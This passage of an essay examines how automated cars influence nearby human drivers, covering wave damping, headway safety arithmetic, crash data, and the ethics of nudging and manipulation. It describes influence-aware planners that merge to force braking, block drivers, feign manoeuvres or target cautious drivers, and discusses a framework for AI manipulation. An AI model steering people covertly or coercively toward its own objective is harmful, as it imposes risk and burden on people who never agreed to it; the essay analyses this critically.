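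Reddy and colleagues varied a car's appearance and driving style separately. Each of their 47 participants drove a simulator behind a car that looked either automated or ordinary. That car and the surrounding traffic drove in either an automated or a human style. In the automated style, cars kept strictly to the speed limit and held constant headways. The researchers then fitted a standard car-following model to each drive.

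The automated look reduced the distance drivers kept at a standstill by about 1.5 metres. The abstract also reports shorter headways, but that difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between participants. The standstill result is uncertain too, because in the same model the estimated effect of the automated look almost disappears when the car also drives in the automated style. The data are too noisy to be sure of this, however.

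An automated car's appearance may affect other drivers mainly through what they already believe about such cars. In a field test by Zhao and colleagues (2020), summarised by Reddy and colleagues, people who trusted automated cars followed a recognisable one more closely, and sceptics stayed further back. When the car was not recognisable, there was no difference. Because these reactions offset each other, the average effect can be near zero even if almost everyone reacts. Half of the Dutch participants kept a longer headway behind the automated-looking car and half kept a shorter one, but measurement error could produce the same split. Satellite positioning in the Dutch test was accurate only to 4 metres, while the 0.15-second difference in the Waymo data is just 2.5 metres at 60 km/h.

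An automated car's driving style affects other drivers even when they don't know the car is automated. Reddy and colleagues describe a test in which drivers followed an unmarked car with an automated car's speed profile. Their speed varied about 19 per cent less, and their acceleration about 24 per cent less, than when they followed a car with a human speed profile.

The automated cars' driving style also seems to explain why studies of the penetration rate disagree. In a simulator study by de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij (2023), the automated cars kept short headways, and participants' median headway fell from 2.09 seconds with no automated cars to 1.35 seconds when all the other cars were automated. Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022) gave their automated cars long headways. On the main highway, participants' average headway rose from 3 to 3.5 seconds, which suggests people copy the spacing around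 them. But near on-ramps it fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds, perhaps because the lane there was more congested.

*Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* found that aggressive and moderate drivers felt less comfortable behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one, and that aggressive drivers also felt less safe. Measuring speed or fuel use would not capture these effects.

### What a shorter headway costs

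At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a driver who cuts their headway from 1.8 to 1.5 seconds shortens the gap from 45 to 37.5 metres. If every driver did the same and cars were 5 metres long, a lane at that speed could carry about 2,120 cars an hour instead of 1,800. But a driver with the shorter headway has 0.3 seconds less to notice that the car ahead is braking.

How much that matters depends on how far the car ahead slows down. Let $h$ be the headway, $v$ the speed of both cars, $S$ the amount by which the car ahead slows, and $\tau$ the delay before the driver behind responds. If that driver then brakes exactly as the car ahead did, the gap shrinks to

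$$g_{\min} = hv - \tau S.$$

Take a driver who has glanced away and responds after 1.6 seconds:

| Slowdown of the car ahead | Gap left, starting from 45 m | Gap left, starting from 37.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 37 m | 29.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 29 m | 21.5 m |
| 25 m/s (a full stop) | 5 m | Collision |

Suppose wave damping reduces a slowdown from 10 metres per second to 5. The steadier traffic then makes up for the shorter headway, because a driver with that headway still has 29.5 metres left, slightly more than the 29 metres a driver with the longer headway would have had in the undamped wave.

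Wave damping doesn't prevent emergency stops for a pedestrian or a fallen load. If the car ahead makes such a stop, the driver with the shorter headway hits it. The impact is at about 20 km/h if both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared.

Whether drivers are safer overall depends on what share of dangerous slowdowns is caused by waves. Suppose damping halves the slowdowns caused by waves, but shorter headways make each remaining dangerous slowdown 50 per cent more likely to end in a crash. If waves cause 80 per cent of dangerous slowdowns, the total falls by 40 per cent and crashes fall by 10 per cent. If waves cause only 40 per cent, the total falls by 20 per cent but crashes rise by 20 per cent. Less braking in a trial is therefore not enough to show that the road is safer.

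Shorter headways can also undo some of the damping. Under the usual rule, a line of cars is string stable if the headway is at least twice the drivers' adjustment time. Drivers therefore have 0.9 seconds to adjust at a headway of 1.8 seconds, but only 0.75 seconds at a headway of 1.5. A steady car might lead the people behind it to follow so closely that the next wave grows.

Automated cars are also not always steady. Wen's analysis found that, compared with other drivers, those behind Waymo cars varied their speed less at higher speeds but more at low speeds. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025), which studied a dense city area with many traffic lights and pedestrians, suggests that automated cars there may drive too cautiously or reactively, and that people may find a human driver's actions easier to anticipate. On such streets, a driver behind an automated car could have less room and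 a less predictable car ahead.

Crash records are more reassuring. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that other vehicles ran into the back of driverless Waymo cars 40 per cent less often per mile than into the back of human-driven cars in the same areas and years. If people do follow Waymo cars more closely, this has not made the cars more likely to be hit from behind than the average human driver's car.

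This is consistent with earlier reports that being hit from behind is the most common crash for automated cars, because a crash type can become rarer and still make up a larger share of the total. Teoh and colleagues found that the rate for all crashes was 68 per cent lower for Waymo cars than for human drivers. If human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and another vehicle hits them from behind in 30 of those, Waymo cars would have 32 crashes over the same distance, of which 18 (56 per cent) would be of that type.

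This evidence may not fully apply to wave damping, because Waymo's cars are self-driving taxis, not motorway cars designed to open a long gap. The crash rate also depends on both the drivers behind and the Waymo car, which may brake more gently or earlier than people do, so those drivers could have become less careful and still had fewer crashes.

### Whether the influence lasts

If a car always gives way, other road users do best by going first. Alhuraish and colleagues cite Adam Millard-Ball (2018), who made this game-theoretic argument mainly about pedestrians. He predicted that people would take more advantage of automated cars as they learned how the cars behave. There is some evidence that people already do this under pressure. Soni and colleagues cite a German simulator study in which hurried drivers were more willing to pull out at a junction in front of an automated car.

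There is weaker evidence that drivers learn from repeated encounters. Each Dutch participant met the automated-looking car six times. Those who followed it for a while before overtaking left less headway when moving back in from one encounter to the next, but those who overtook without slowing down first showed no such decrease. Six encounters in a single session are also weak evidence of how a commuter would drive after a year.

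People may also relax as an experiment goes on. In Reddy's simulator, participants stopped 2 to 3 metres closer to the car ahead in their second and fourth drives than in their first, whatever kind of car it was. This change was bigger than the one produced by making the car look automated. If a study always showed people the ordinary car first, researchers could easily mistake growing familiarity with the simulator for a response to automation.

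What people hear about the cars may affect their behavior as much as experience does. Before the last three encounters, Soni and colleagues gave about half the participants a note saying that the car drove very safely and could predict what others would do. The smallest gap these participants would accept fell from an average of 8.8 seconds to 7.6. The others read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their average fell only from 6.7 to 6.5. With eight or nine people in each group, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If the effect is real, though, manufacturers that advertise a car's caution could encourage people to cut in front of it.

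It is still unclear whether drivers stop responding to a manoeuvre after seeing it repeatedly. Wave damping is partly protected against this, because a driver who stays in the lane has to follow the steady car even if they know what it is doing. Targeted influence is much less protected, because a driver who has seen such cars back off may decide not to brake.

In the scoring example, a car that can pull back had an expected score of $3 - 4q$, where $q$ is the probability that the driver does not brake. Suppose that 5 per cent of drivers refuse to brake at first, and half refuse once they have learned that the car will pull back. The score falls from 2.8 to 1, which is still higher than the score for waiting, so the software would keep attempting merges. Drivers would face just as many cars moving towards their lane, but only about half as many merges would be completed.

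A driver model fitted in the first month would also go out of date. To find out how quickly, researchers would have to return to the same road over many months and record cut-ins, headways and refusals each time. Soni's and Reddy's groups both call for longer studies of this kind.

### An account by group

An average for the whole road can hide who gains and who loses. A useful account has a row for each group of people and keeps time, fuel, comfort and crash risk separate until the end. It compares each group's outcomes with what would have happened without the automated car, and shows how good the evidence is. In the table, "measured" means researchers observed the effect on a road or among human participants, "modelled" means it was calculated or simulated, and "open" means there is no usable figure.

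| Group | Possible gains | Possible losses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's occupant | Smoother ride, less fuel | Closer cut-ins, lost places in the queue | Measured: smaller gaps at cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars. Open: time lost |
| Driver directly behind | Fewer and smaller slowdowns | Discomfort, delay, less room to brake | Measured: 58% lower speed variance up to 200 m behind one car, in one wave; less comfort for some drivers. Open: delay |
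| Drivers far behind | Weaker waves | Delay, secondary waves | Measured: speed variance up to 1,400 m behind the same car, between 34% lower and 5% higher depending on the baseline. Modelled: delay from jam absorption |
| Drivers in other lanes | Space to move into | Sudden lane changes by drivers avoiding the car | Measured: waves continued in a lane with no automated car. Open: time gained or lost |
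| Residents beside the road | Cleaner air, less noise | More traffic if a smoother road attracts it | Modelled: 29 to 36% less nitrogen oxides from passenger cars under near-perfect smoothing. Open: air quality, noise and extra traffic |

Most of the measurements are of speed, which is easy to record. The losses people would be most likely to complain about, such as delay and a worse journey in the next lane, are mostly unmeasured. Leaving them out of an assessment treats them as zero and will make the scheme look better than anyone has shown it to be.

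An example shows why the groups need separate rows. Suppose a wave-damping car cuts fuel use by 15 per cent for the 18 drivers closest behind it over 5 kilometres of stop-and-go traffic. A driver who would have used half a litre saves 0.075 litres, or 7.5 cents if fuel costs $1 a litre. If drivers value their time at $15 an hour, that saving is worth 18 seconds. If each cut-in ahead of the automated car delays the driver by 2 seconds, nine cut-ins cancel the saving.

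Meanwhile, the drivers in the next lane have gained those 18 seconds. If the two lanes are equally busy, the time lost and gained cancel out, and the net effect for the whole road is just the fuel saving. But the drivers who saved the fuel are no better off, and those too far back in their lane for the damping to reach them have lost 18 seconds without saving any fuel.

Averages within a group can mislead as well. In Chen's experiment, differences between individual drivers accounted for 52 to 77 per cent of the variation in the main results. In Reddy's, drivers over 70 kept about a second more headway than those under 45, so more people may cut in front of them. An account should therefore show how the worst-affected drivers fare as well as the average one.

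It also matters whether the same people lose each time. A daily commuter will sometimes be directly behind an automated car, sometimes far behind and sometimes in the next lane, so gains and losses may even out over a year. They don't for someone who always joins at a junction where the automated cars hold traffic back, or for a resident who never uses the road but breathes the exhaust from any extra traffic. Judging whether such an unequal burden is justified requires more than a single average.

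## When influence without consent can be justified

A wave-damping car cannot get consent from the drivers behind it, because they change from minute to minute, the car has no way to communicate with them, and most will never know what kind of car they are following. Choosing to drive does not amount to consent either. Many people have no other way to get to work, and accepting ordinary traffic does not mean accepting any manoeuvre a manufacturer later invents. Anyone defending the influence therefore has to justify it without relying on consent.

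### No driving style is neutral

One defence is that influence is unavoidable. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine the director of a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. The director could put the healthiest food first, arrange the food at random, or try to make the customers as fat as possible. Giving customers what they would have chosen on their own may be impossible, because what they choose depends partly on the order. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the director, who will influence the customers anyway, may as well do it for their benefit. Sunstein (2015), in *The Ethics of Nudging*, argues that every choice has a setting that affects it, which he calls its choice architecture, so it is pointless to object to choice architecture as such.

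An engineer who sets a car's headway is in a similar position. A short headway passes braking on to the drivers behind, a long one encourages other drivers to cut in, and anything in between does a little of both. Copying the average human driver is not neutral either, because the car could repeat people's habits of speeding, following too closely, and stopping more readily for some pedestrians than others depending on their age and race. Traffic law does not determine the choice, because it permits many headways.

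The engineer also has less excuse than an ordinary driver for ignoring the effects, because a software setting affects traffic around every car that runs it and the manufacturer can measure the result. A person who follows too closely affects a few cars on one trip.

Still, a road differs from a cafeteria in two important ways. Customers may have no firm preference between salad and cake, but drivers stuck behind a slow car know they would rather go faster. Sunstein and Thaler also insist that people should generally be free to opt out, and in the most cautious versions of their proposal, opting out takes almost no effort, like walking past the salad. A driver who wants to get away from a wave-damping car has to change lanes, and in dense traffic there may be no space.

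The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) contains a more damaging objection. Jones is on the way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does nothing to excuse him. Similarly, every car makes other drivers brake now and then, but that does not excuse braking to push a particular driver out of a lane.

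The objection works better against targeted influence than against smoothing. Suppose Jones had instead looked for the place to stand where he would bump the fewest people. He would still be choosing deliberately, and because of the effect on others, but nobody would complain. The bump wrongs the rival because Jones's plan depends on the rival's loss, and choosing the best place to stand doesn't depend on anyone losing. An engineer who has to choose some headway, and picks the one that causes the least braking, is more like Jones in this second case.

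Every driving style affects other people, so engineers may, and arguably must, take a car's effects on them into account. That does not entitle engineers to aim at whatever effect they like. Sunstein accepts this limit, since he thinks it reasonable to object to particular nudges.

### Helping the driver or helping everyone else

A second defence is that drivers who close gaps already harm the people behind them, so a car that restrains them only reduces that harm. This defence depends on who the influence is meant to benefit.

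*When is green nudging ethically permissible?* (DesRoches, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) defines a nudge as a feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing their financial incentives. An employer who enrols workers in a pension plan unless they opt out is nudging them for their own good, whereas an electricity company that puts households on a green tariff unless they opt out is nudging them mainly for the good of others.

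Many of the usual objections to nudging concern paternalism, or interfering with people for their own benefit. DesRoches and colleagues argue that these objections have less force when the aim is to protect others. They appeal to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may restrict a person's liberty to prevent harm to others. Sunstein and Thaler had already allowed for nudging people for the benefit of others, which they called "libertarian benevolence".

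Wave damping mixes the two kinds. The driver directly behind gets a smoother ride and, by driving more steadily, helps the people further back. But a damping car is only partly a nudge. It occupies the road ahead, so the driver behind has to adjust to it or go round, whereas a pension default works through inertia or inattention.

The public may not share the philosophers' preference for nudges that protect others. In a commentary on the ethics of nudging, Samson mentions opinion research that found people significantly less willing to accept nudges that benefit society than those that benefit the person nudged. Self-interest could explain this, but a road authority planning to defend wave damping as a public service should expect some resistance.

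DesRoches and colleagues compare two ways of deciding whether a nudge for the public good is permissible. A strict no-harm rule permits a nudge only if it leaves nobody worse off, including the people nudged. They reject this rule because it would forbid a nudge that slightly inconvenienced a few people to prevent a catastrophe, and because it treats a small harm to a few and a large harm to many as equally impermissible. In their own model, a nudge is permissible if and only if it works, it is cost-effective, and any losses to the people nudged, including lost autonomy, time or money, do not outweigh the benefit.

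Whether wave damping is justified depends on which of these rules applies. In the earlier example of repeated cut-ins, drivers too far back to save any fuel still lost time, so the no-harm rule forbids the scheme. The weighing rule permits it because the next lane gained as much time as theirs lost, which leaves the fuel saving as a net benefit.

The weighing rule also requires evidence that an intervention works, because one that doesn't work fails the first condition. The best road evidence for wave damping comes from one car in one traffic wave. The best evidence for clearing a lane to make room for platoons comes from a simulation of 20 vehicles. An official could accept the whole philosophical argument and still conclude that there is too little evidence to allow lane clearing on public roads.

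The best reply to the harm argument is that Mill's principle permits restraining only people who harm others, while a wave-damping car restrains whoever is behind it, including careful drivers who always leave a long gap. Even drivers who do amplify waves each add very little. DesRoches and colleagues reserve the word "harm" for costs large enough to require redress, and one needless burst of acceleration hardly qualifies, even though a thousand of them cause a traffic jam.

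Preventing only dangerous driving is easier to justify, because nobody has a legal or moral right to speed or tailgate. Wave damping also holds back drivers who want to close a gap without breaking any rule, so it is more like a pollution tax than a penalty for bad driving. A tax can be fair to people who have done nothing wrong, but only if it is modest and does not keep falling on the same few people.

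### The comparison with speed humps

Road authorities routinely influence how people drive without asking each driver. They build speed humps, narrow the lanes outside schools and lower variable speed limits when a queue forms. If a speed hump may slow everyone down without their consent, it is not obvious why an automated vehicle should not be allowed to do the same.

But a speed hump has several features that a wave-damping car lacks. Drivers can see it and know what it is for. It stays in one place and treats everyone who crosses it alike, and residents can petition the public body that owns it to remove it. A wave-damping car moves around, gives no sign of its purpose, and may follow settings that a private company chose.

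A variable speed limit is a closer match because it too slows drivers before they reach a jam, and it shows how a damping scheme could gain some of the missing features. A road authority could publish the rule that the cars follow, limit the delay they may cause, and put up signs where they operate. The comparison therefore gives good support to wave damping under public rules, but much less to damping that a manufacturer adopts on its own. It gives almost no support to targeted influence, because a speed hump affects every driver who crosses it.

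Defenders of wave damping can add that the people it influences share in the gain, but benefiting from something is not the same as consenting to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who object to a nudge as manipulative do not usually withdraw the objection on learning that it helped its target. Sharing in the gain can still give people a reason to accept the scheme as a general rule. This applies to commuters whose gains and losses even out over a year, but not to people who lose every time.

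### Small risks imposed on many people

Targeted influence usually adds some danger, though often very little. Suppose a merge that forces another driver to brake causes a serious injury once in ten million times. A person who made ten such merges a day for 50 years would make 182,500 of them, with less than a 2 per cent chance of ever seriously injuring anyone, and it would be odd to expect that person to worry about it.

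A manufacturer with 100,000 cars on the road, each making ten such merges a day, would cause 365 million merges and about 36 serious injuries a year. Nobody can predict who will be injured, but the manufacturer can predict roughly how many people will be. Each merge is no riskier than when an individual driver does it out of habit, but the manufacturer is choosing a policy for its whole fleet and needs to justify the injuries it can predict.

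One way to judge whether the influence is justified is to add up its benefits and harms. If each merge saves the automated car's passenger 20 seconds, the fleet saves about 2 million hours a year, worth $30 million at $15 an hour. The benefits of the merges then outweigh the harms only if a serious injury is valued at less than about $830,000.

Many philosophers would object to adding up gains and losses across people, whatever figures are used, because the passengers save time while other people are injured, and saving many strangers twenty seconds each does not compensate someone for a broken spine. They would instead compare what each person can expect to gain or lose. If the surrounding drivers also save time, perhaps because the merges keep the whole road moving, each of them may gain more than they risk. If only the passengers gain, the surrounding drivers have a legitimate complaint,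 however large the total benefit.

The risk may also fall unevenly. An influence-aware planner looks for a driver who will brake, so it has a reason to prefer cautious ones. Suppose a fifth of drivers are cautious, and the planner can choose among three drivers in the next lane. At least one of the three will be cautious with probability

$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488.$$

If the car merges in front of a cautious driver whenever it can, a fifth of the drivers face 49 per cent of the merges, almost four times as many each as the other drivers. Older drivers kept longer headways in Reddy's simulator, so many of the people who repeatedly have to brake could be older.

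This burden does not even out over a year, because it depends on a driver's character rather than their place in traffic. It is also hard to remove by design, because choosing the driver most likely to brake makes each merge safer but also makes the pattern unfair.

Refusing to influence other drivers also has drawbacks. A car that waits for a perfect gap may block the lane behind it. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023), every strategy proposed so far for coordinating automated cars with other road users has compromised some human value, such as safety, democracy or accountability.

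### What counts as manipulation

Critics are likely to call these planners manipulative. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several accounts of manipulation.

Some philosophers think that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. In an influential version of this idea, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. But nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative, even though their targets can hardly fail to notice them.

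Others think manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator gets someone to believe something false, feel an emotion that does not fit the situation or attend to the wrong thing. This account covers Iago's treatment of Othello but again leaves out nagging. A third group treats manipulation as pressure that makes refusing unpleasant but not unreasonable.

The philosopher Joel Rudinow describes a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer believes him and takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist there sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. The man gets his way with the officer by tricking him, and with the psychiatrist by arranging matters so that she has to do what he wants. Philosophers disagree about whether the psychiatrist's case also counts as manipulation,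 and most targeted driving manoeuvres resemble that case.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how the concept of manipulation applies to software that may influence people in ways its designers never planned. It describes four features that a definition might use (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) but does not settle on one definition.

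A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises the score it receives in training. To check for this, Carroll and colleagues suggest drawing a diagram of causes and looking for a path from the system's actions, through the person's behaviour, to the score. In the merging case, the car edges over, the other driver brakes, the car changes lane sooner and the score goes up.

A system may have an incentive without acting on it, so Carroll and colleagues also consider intent. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects its objective. They take no position on whether it has a mind. Intent is hard to establish for a chatbot, but easier for a planner like Sadigh's, which explicitly calculates the driver's response.

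An inspector could test for it by replacing the driver model with one in which the driver ignores the car. In the earlier example, the car that slowed in front of another driver would then have kept its speed, so it slowed in order to slow the driver. The test is less conclusive for the learned wave-damping controllers. Their training rewarded lower fuel use among simulated followers, which gave them the incentive, but on the road they do not predict how anyone will respond.

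Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do or think. An unmarked wave-damping car is highly covert because the driver behind can see its speed but not the reason for it.

Judging harm, the last feature, requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and the result depends on what one imagines in the car's place. A wave-damping car may well be better than a human driver who closes every gap, or a car with ordinary adaptive cruise control, but any car in front is a hindrance compared with an empty road. Carroll and colleagues face the same problem with social media, where nobody agrees on what a user's opinions would have been without the recommendations.

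They also mention proposals to count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it is harmful, and object that these would condemn teaching software, whose purpose is to change what students believe. The proposals would also condemn wave damping.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because people who know about the influence are either persuaded, if they agree to it, or coerced, if they do not. They cite a definition of coercion as limiting someone's acceptable choices to a single option. This fits a committed merge fairly well, since the other driver's only alternative to braking is to crash. On this view, most targeted manoeuvres are too open to be manipulation, but a manufacturer that proves its cars do not manipulate anyone has not shown that they do nothing wrong.

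Covertness is an imperfect test for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. If the definition extended to surrounding drivers, it would cover an unmarked damping car. A bumper sticker reading "this car smooths traffic" would take the car outside the definition but change almost nothing about how it affected the drivers behind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good rough indicator of manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

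The encyclopedia quotes a narrower idea from the philosopher Alan Strudler that fits driving better. Strudler is concerned with influence that succeeds only because the person doesn't know how it works. Wave damping doesn't depend on such ignorance, since a driver who knows exactly what the car ahead is doing still has to follow it.

### Five questions about a manoeuvre

Someone who has to approve a car can do so before philosophers agree on a definition of manipulation. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Anne Barnhill recommends finding the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is objectionable. The arguments so far suggest five such features, which can be phrased as questions.

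1. **Is the driver's choice left open?** The defence of nudging relies on people being able to opt out, and coercion consists in leaving them one acceptable option.
2. **Does the manoeuvre add risk?** A risk too small for one driver to think about can injure many people when a fleet repeats it.
3. **Does it work only if the driver misunderstands it?** If so, it depends on trickery, and explaining it to the public would stop it working.
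4. **Would the driver accept the general rule?** The driver has to answer without knowing whether they will be in the automated car, behind it or in the next lane.
5. **Is the burden shared?** A cost that would be trivial once can be unfair if the same people keep paying it.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer honestly, because designers easily imagine that other people would agree with them, and imagined agreement is not consent. People also differ over how much delay cleaner air is worth, so designers have to ask them. The question is still useful because people would so clearly reject some rules that no survey is needed.

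The answers to these questions should not be added up into a score out of five, because a manoeuvre that kills someone every week is unjustified even if it leaves the choice open and shares the burden.

| Question | Holding a steady gap | Merging to make a driver slow | Blocking to force a lane change | Feigning a manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice left open? | Yes, where there is room to change lane | Only until the car commits | No | Only in appearance |
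| Risk added? | Uncertain: fewer slowdowns, but followers may close up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works only if misunderstood? | No | No | No | Yes |
| General rule acceptable? | Probably, if delays are small | For a necessary merge, but not for policing speed | In emergencies | No |
| Burden shared? | Mostly | Less so if the planner seeks out cautious drivers | Not if the fleet always clears the same lane | No: it falls on drivers who trust signals |

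**Holding a steady gap** does well, but the answer to the first question depends on the other cars in the fleet. Testing a single car would not reveal this, because one damping car leaves the next lane free. If several travel side by side, they form a moving roadblock, and the drivers behind them have no choice but to follow.

When its lane is about to end, an automated vehicle has to merge, and the driver who makes room loses about 2 seconds. Nearly everyone needs to merge like this at some point, so nearly everyone has a reason to accept a rule that drivers should make room. The other driver also has longer to choose whether to make room if the vehicle starts merging only while it can still pull back.

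In Sadigh's experiment, by contrast, the car merged because its objective penalised the other driver's speed. Even if that driver was speeding, pulling in front of them creates the kind of danger that speed limits exist to prevent. It also has a private car enforcing the speed limit, a job most people would rather leave to the police, who have to identify themselves.

**Blocking to force a lane change** deliberately takes away the driver's choice, so it needs a strong reason, such as keeping traffic away from a crash just ahead. Making room for platoons is a weak reason while automated cars are rare, because the gain in capacity is then very small even in theory.

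In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, an automated car blocked a driver to get them into a faster lane. The blocking was meant to help the driver, and it worked. But the driver was slow only because the automated car was in the way, and that car could have changed lanes or sped up instead. Even philosophers who think a good result can justify manipulation generally agree that it is better to get the result without manipulating anyone, and the same applies to blocking.

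**Feigning a manoeuvre** means, for example, signalling and drifting towards the next lane, with no plan to move over, so that the driver there drops back. This fails the third question because a driver who knew that the car was bluffing would ignore it. It also fails the fourth because, if many cars bluffed, drivers would learn to ignore honest signals too. In the earlier scoring example, genuine merges would no longer be worthwhile if bluffing taught even one driver in ten to ignore a drifting car.

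Probing, in which the car edges towards a driver to find out whether they are paying attention, is a borderline case. Edging over is an honest request if the car will merge once the driver makes room, but it is misleading if the car is only gathering information and will not merge. An attentive driver who knew the car would not merge might carry on regardless, and the software would record them as distracted. In Sadigh's junction test, the car backed up slightly to let the other driver go first, and this signal was honest because the car did give way.

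### Where the theories disagree

The accounts of manipulation differ most on the steady gap, the least dangerous of the four cases. A damping car whose purpose nobody can see is manipulative if manipulation is hidden influence, but not if it is trickery, because the driver behind forms no false belief. The car ahead really is going at 50 km/h, and slowing down to match it is the right response. The no-harm rule forbids the scheme if anyone ends up worse off, while the weighing rule permits it when the gains are large enough.

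The trickery account gives the more sensible answer in this case. People do not know most of the reasons why the cars around them drive as they do. One driver has a cake on the back seat and another is saving fuel, and it would be strange to say that either is manipulating the traffic. A damping car differs in that its designers chose its speed for the effect on others, which is a good reason to publish the scheme but not to forbid it.

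The verdicts are reversed for merging and blocking. Neither manoeuvre is hidden or requires a false belief, so neither is manipulation under the hidden-influence and trickery accounts. Both are manipulation under accounts based on pressure, and under the definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, a manoeuvre that leaves the driver only one acceptable option is coercion. Like Rudinow's psychiatrist, the driver fully understands the situation but has to go along with it.

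The philosopher Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation comes closest to describing what an influence-aware planner does. Renzo argues that manipulators wrong people by using their capacity to reason for the manipulator's ends. A planner that calculates the driver's best response, and then picks the move that makes this response useful to the car, closely fits this description. But Renzo also requires the target to fall short in responding to their own reasons, and a driver who brakes for a merging car has responded to them correctly. So a merge is not manipulation in Renzo's sense, although the driver may still resent that the other car's plan relied on their good sense.

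The accounts nearly agree about feigning, but the weighing rule allows exceptions. Most philosophers reject an absolute ban on manipulation. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A driving equivalent might be a car that feigns a swerve to rouse a driver who is falling asleep.

It would be hard to condemn a human driver who once faked a swerve to rouse a sleepy driver. But a whole fleet programmed to do this would also fake swerves whenever the cars mistook an alert driver for a sleepy one, and people who had been fooled would react more slowly to a real swerve. The car could also use its horn to rouse the driver.

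## Building limits into the car's objective

A limit on influence takes effect only when an engineer builds it into the calculation that selects the car's actions. The engineer can give weight to other people's outcomes, penalize the car for losses it imposes on a neighbouring driver, forbid losses above a certain size, or stop the score from rewarding the car for how other drivers react. These methods can lead to different decisions in the same situation.

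Suppose an automated car is in dense traffic near a slip road, with one other driver, the neighbour, close behind in the next lane. The car can cut in ahead of the neighbour, hold back to make room for cars joining the road, or wait, which changes nothing.

| Option | Car | Neighbour | Ten other drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Cut ahead | +4 s | −3 s | 0 s | +1 s |
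| Hold back | −1 s | −1 s | +0.5 s each | +3 s |

The car cuts ahead if its objective counts only its own time, and holds back if the objective adds up everyone's time. In both cases, the neighbouring driver loses time for someone else's benefit.

### Weighing other people's outcomes

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much a person cares about someone else's reward compared with their own. They express it as an angle, $\varphi$. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use the angle to score actions in traffic:

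$$g = \cos\varphi \cdot r_{\text{self}} + \sin\varphi \cdot r_{\text{other}}.$$

At 0° only one's own reward counts, at 90° only the other person's counts, and at 45° the two count equally. A negative angle describes a competitive person, who gains from the other's loss.

Schwarting and colleagues estimated these angles for human drivers in 92 recorded freeway merges. Using the estimates cut the error in predicting the drivers' paths by 25 per cent compared with a model that treated other cars as moving obstacles. The automated car also needs an angle of its own, and they suggest that the user could set it or that it could vary with the situation, such as becoming more competitive during a merge. Surrounding drivers might object to a more competitive car, since a merge is when they most need it to be considerate.

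In the worked example, cutting ahead scores $4\cos\varphi - 3\sin\varphi$ and holding back scores $-\cos\varphi + 4\sin\varphi$. The car cuts ahead when $\varphi$ is below about 36° and holds back when it is above. It does not wait at any angle between 0° and 90°, so making the car more altruistic by increasing $\varphi$ never fully protects the neighbour.

The formula describes two people, so an engineer who extends it to eleven others must decide whether to add or average their rewards. With an average, the car cuts ahead at 45° and holds back only from about 83°. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), which studies partly altruistic cars at a bottleneck, measures the total delay that one more vehicle adds to the whole system. This is closer to a sum, which, unlike an average, grows with the number of people who each lose a little.

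### What the angle did in one simulation

In *Learn2Drive*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car at three angle settings, 0°, 45° and 90°. The car drove second in a line of five, behind a leader that repeated speeds recorded in ring-road experiments in Tucson in 2016 and ahead of three simulated human drivers. Its "energy" score was based on the square of its acceleration, so it has no physical units. The score rose from 0.02 at 0° to 0.45 at 45° and 0.55 at 90°. The table compares the followers' results with those at 0°.

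| Follower | Speed at 45° | Speed at 90° | Energy score at 45° | Energy score at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +51% | +55% | +109% | +110% |
| Second | +43% | +47% | +51% | +48% |
| Third | +35% | +38% | +65% | +59% |

The gains in speed look large because the selfish car was so slow. Its reward depended only on avoiding acceleration, not on travel time, so it crawled at 1 to 2 metres per second and let the gap ahead grow from 12 to 53 metres. A selfish person would also care about arriving late, so the comparison mostly shows that a car can help the people behind it by no longer obstructing them.

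The training also penalised results in which the car's energy score did not rise with the angle or the followers' speeds did not move closer to their preferred speed. This partly determined the direction of these effects, so only their size is informative. The followers' energy scores rose too, because the designers included the followers' speed in the collective part of the objective but not their energy use.

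### More altruism can mean more influence

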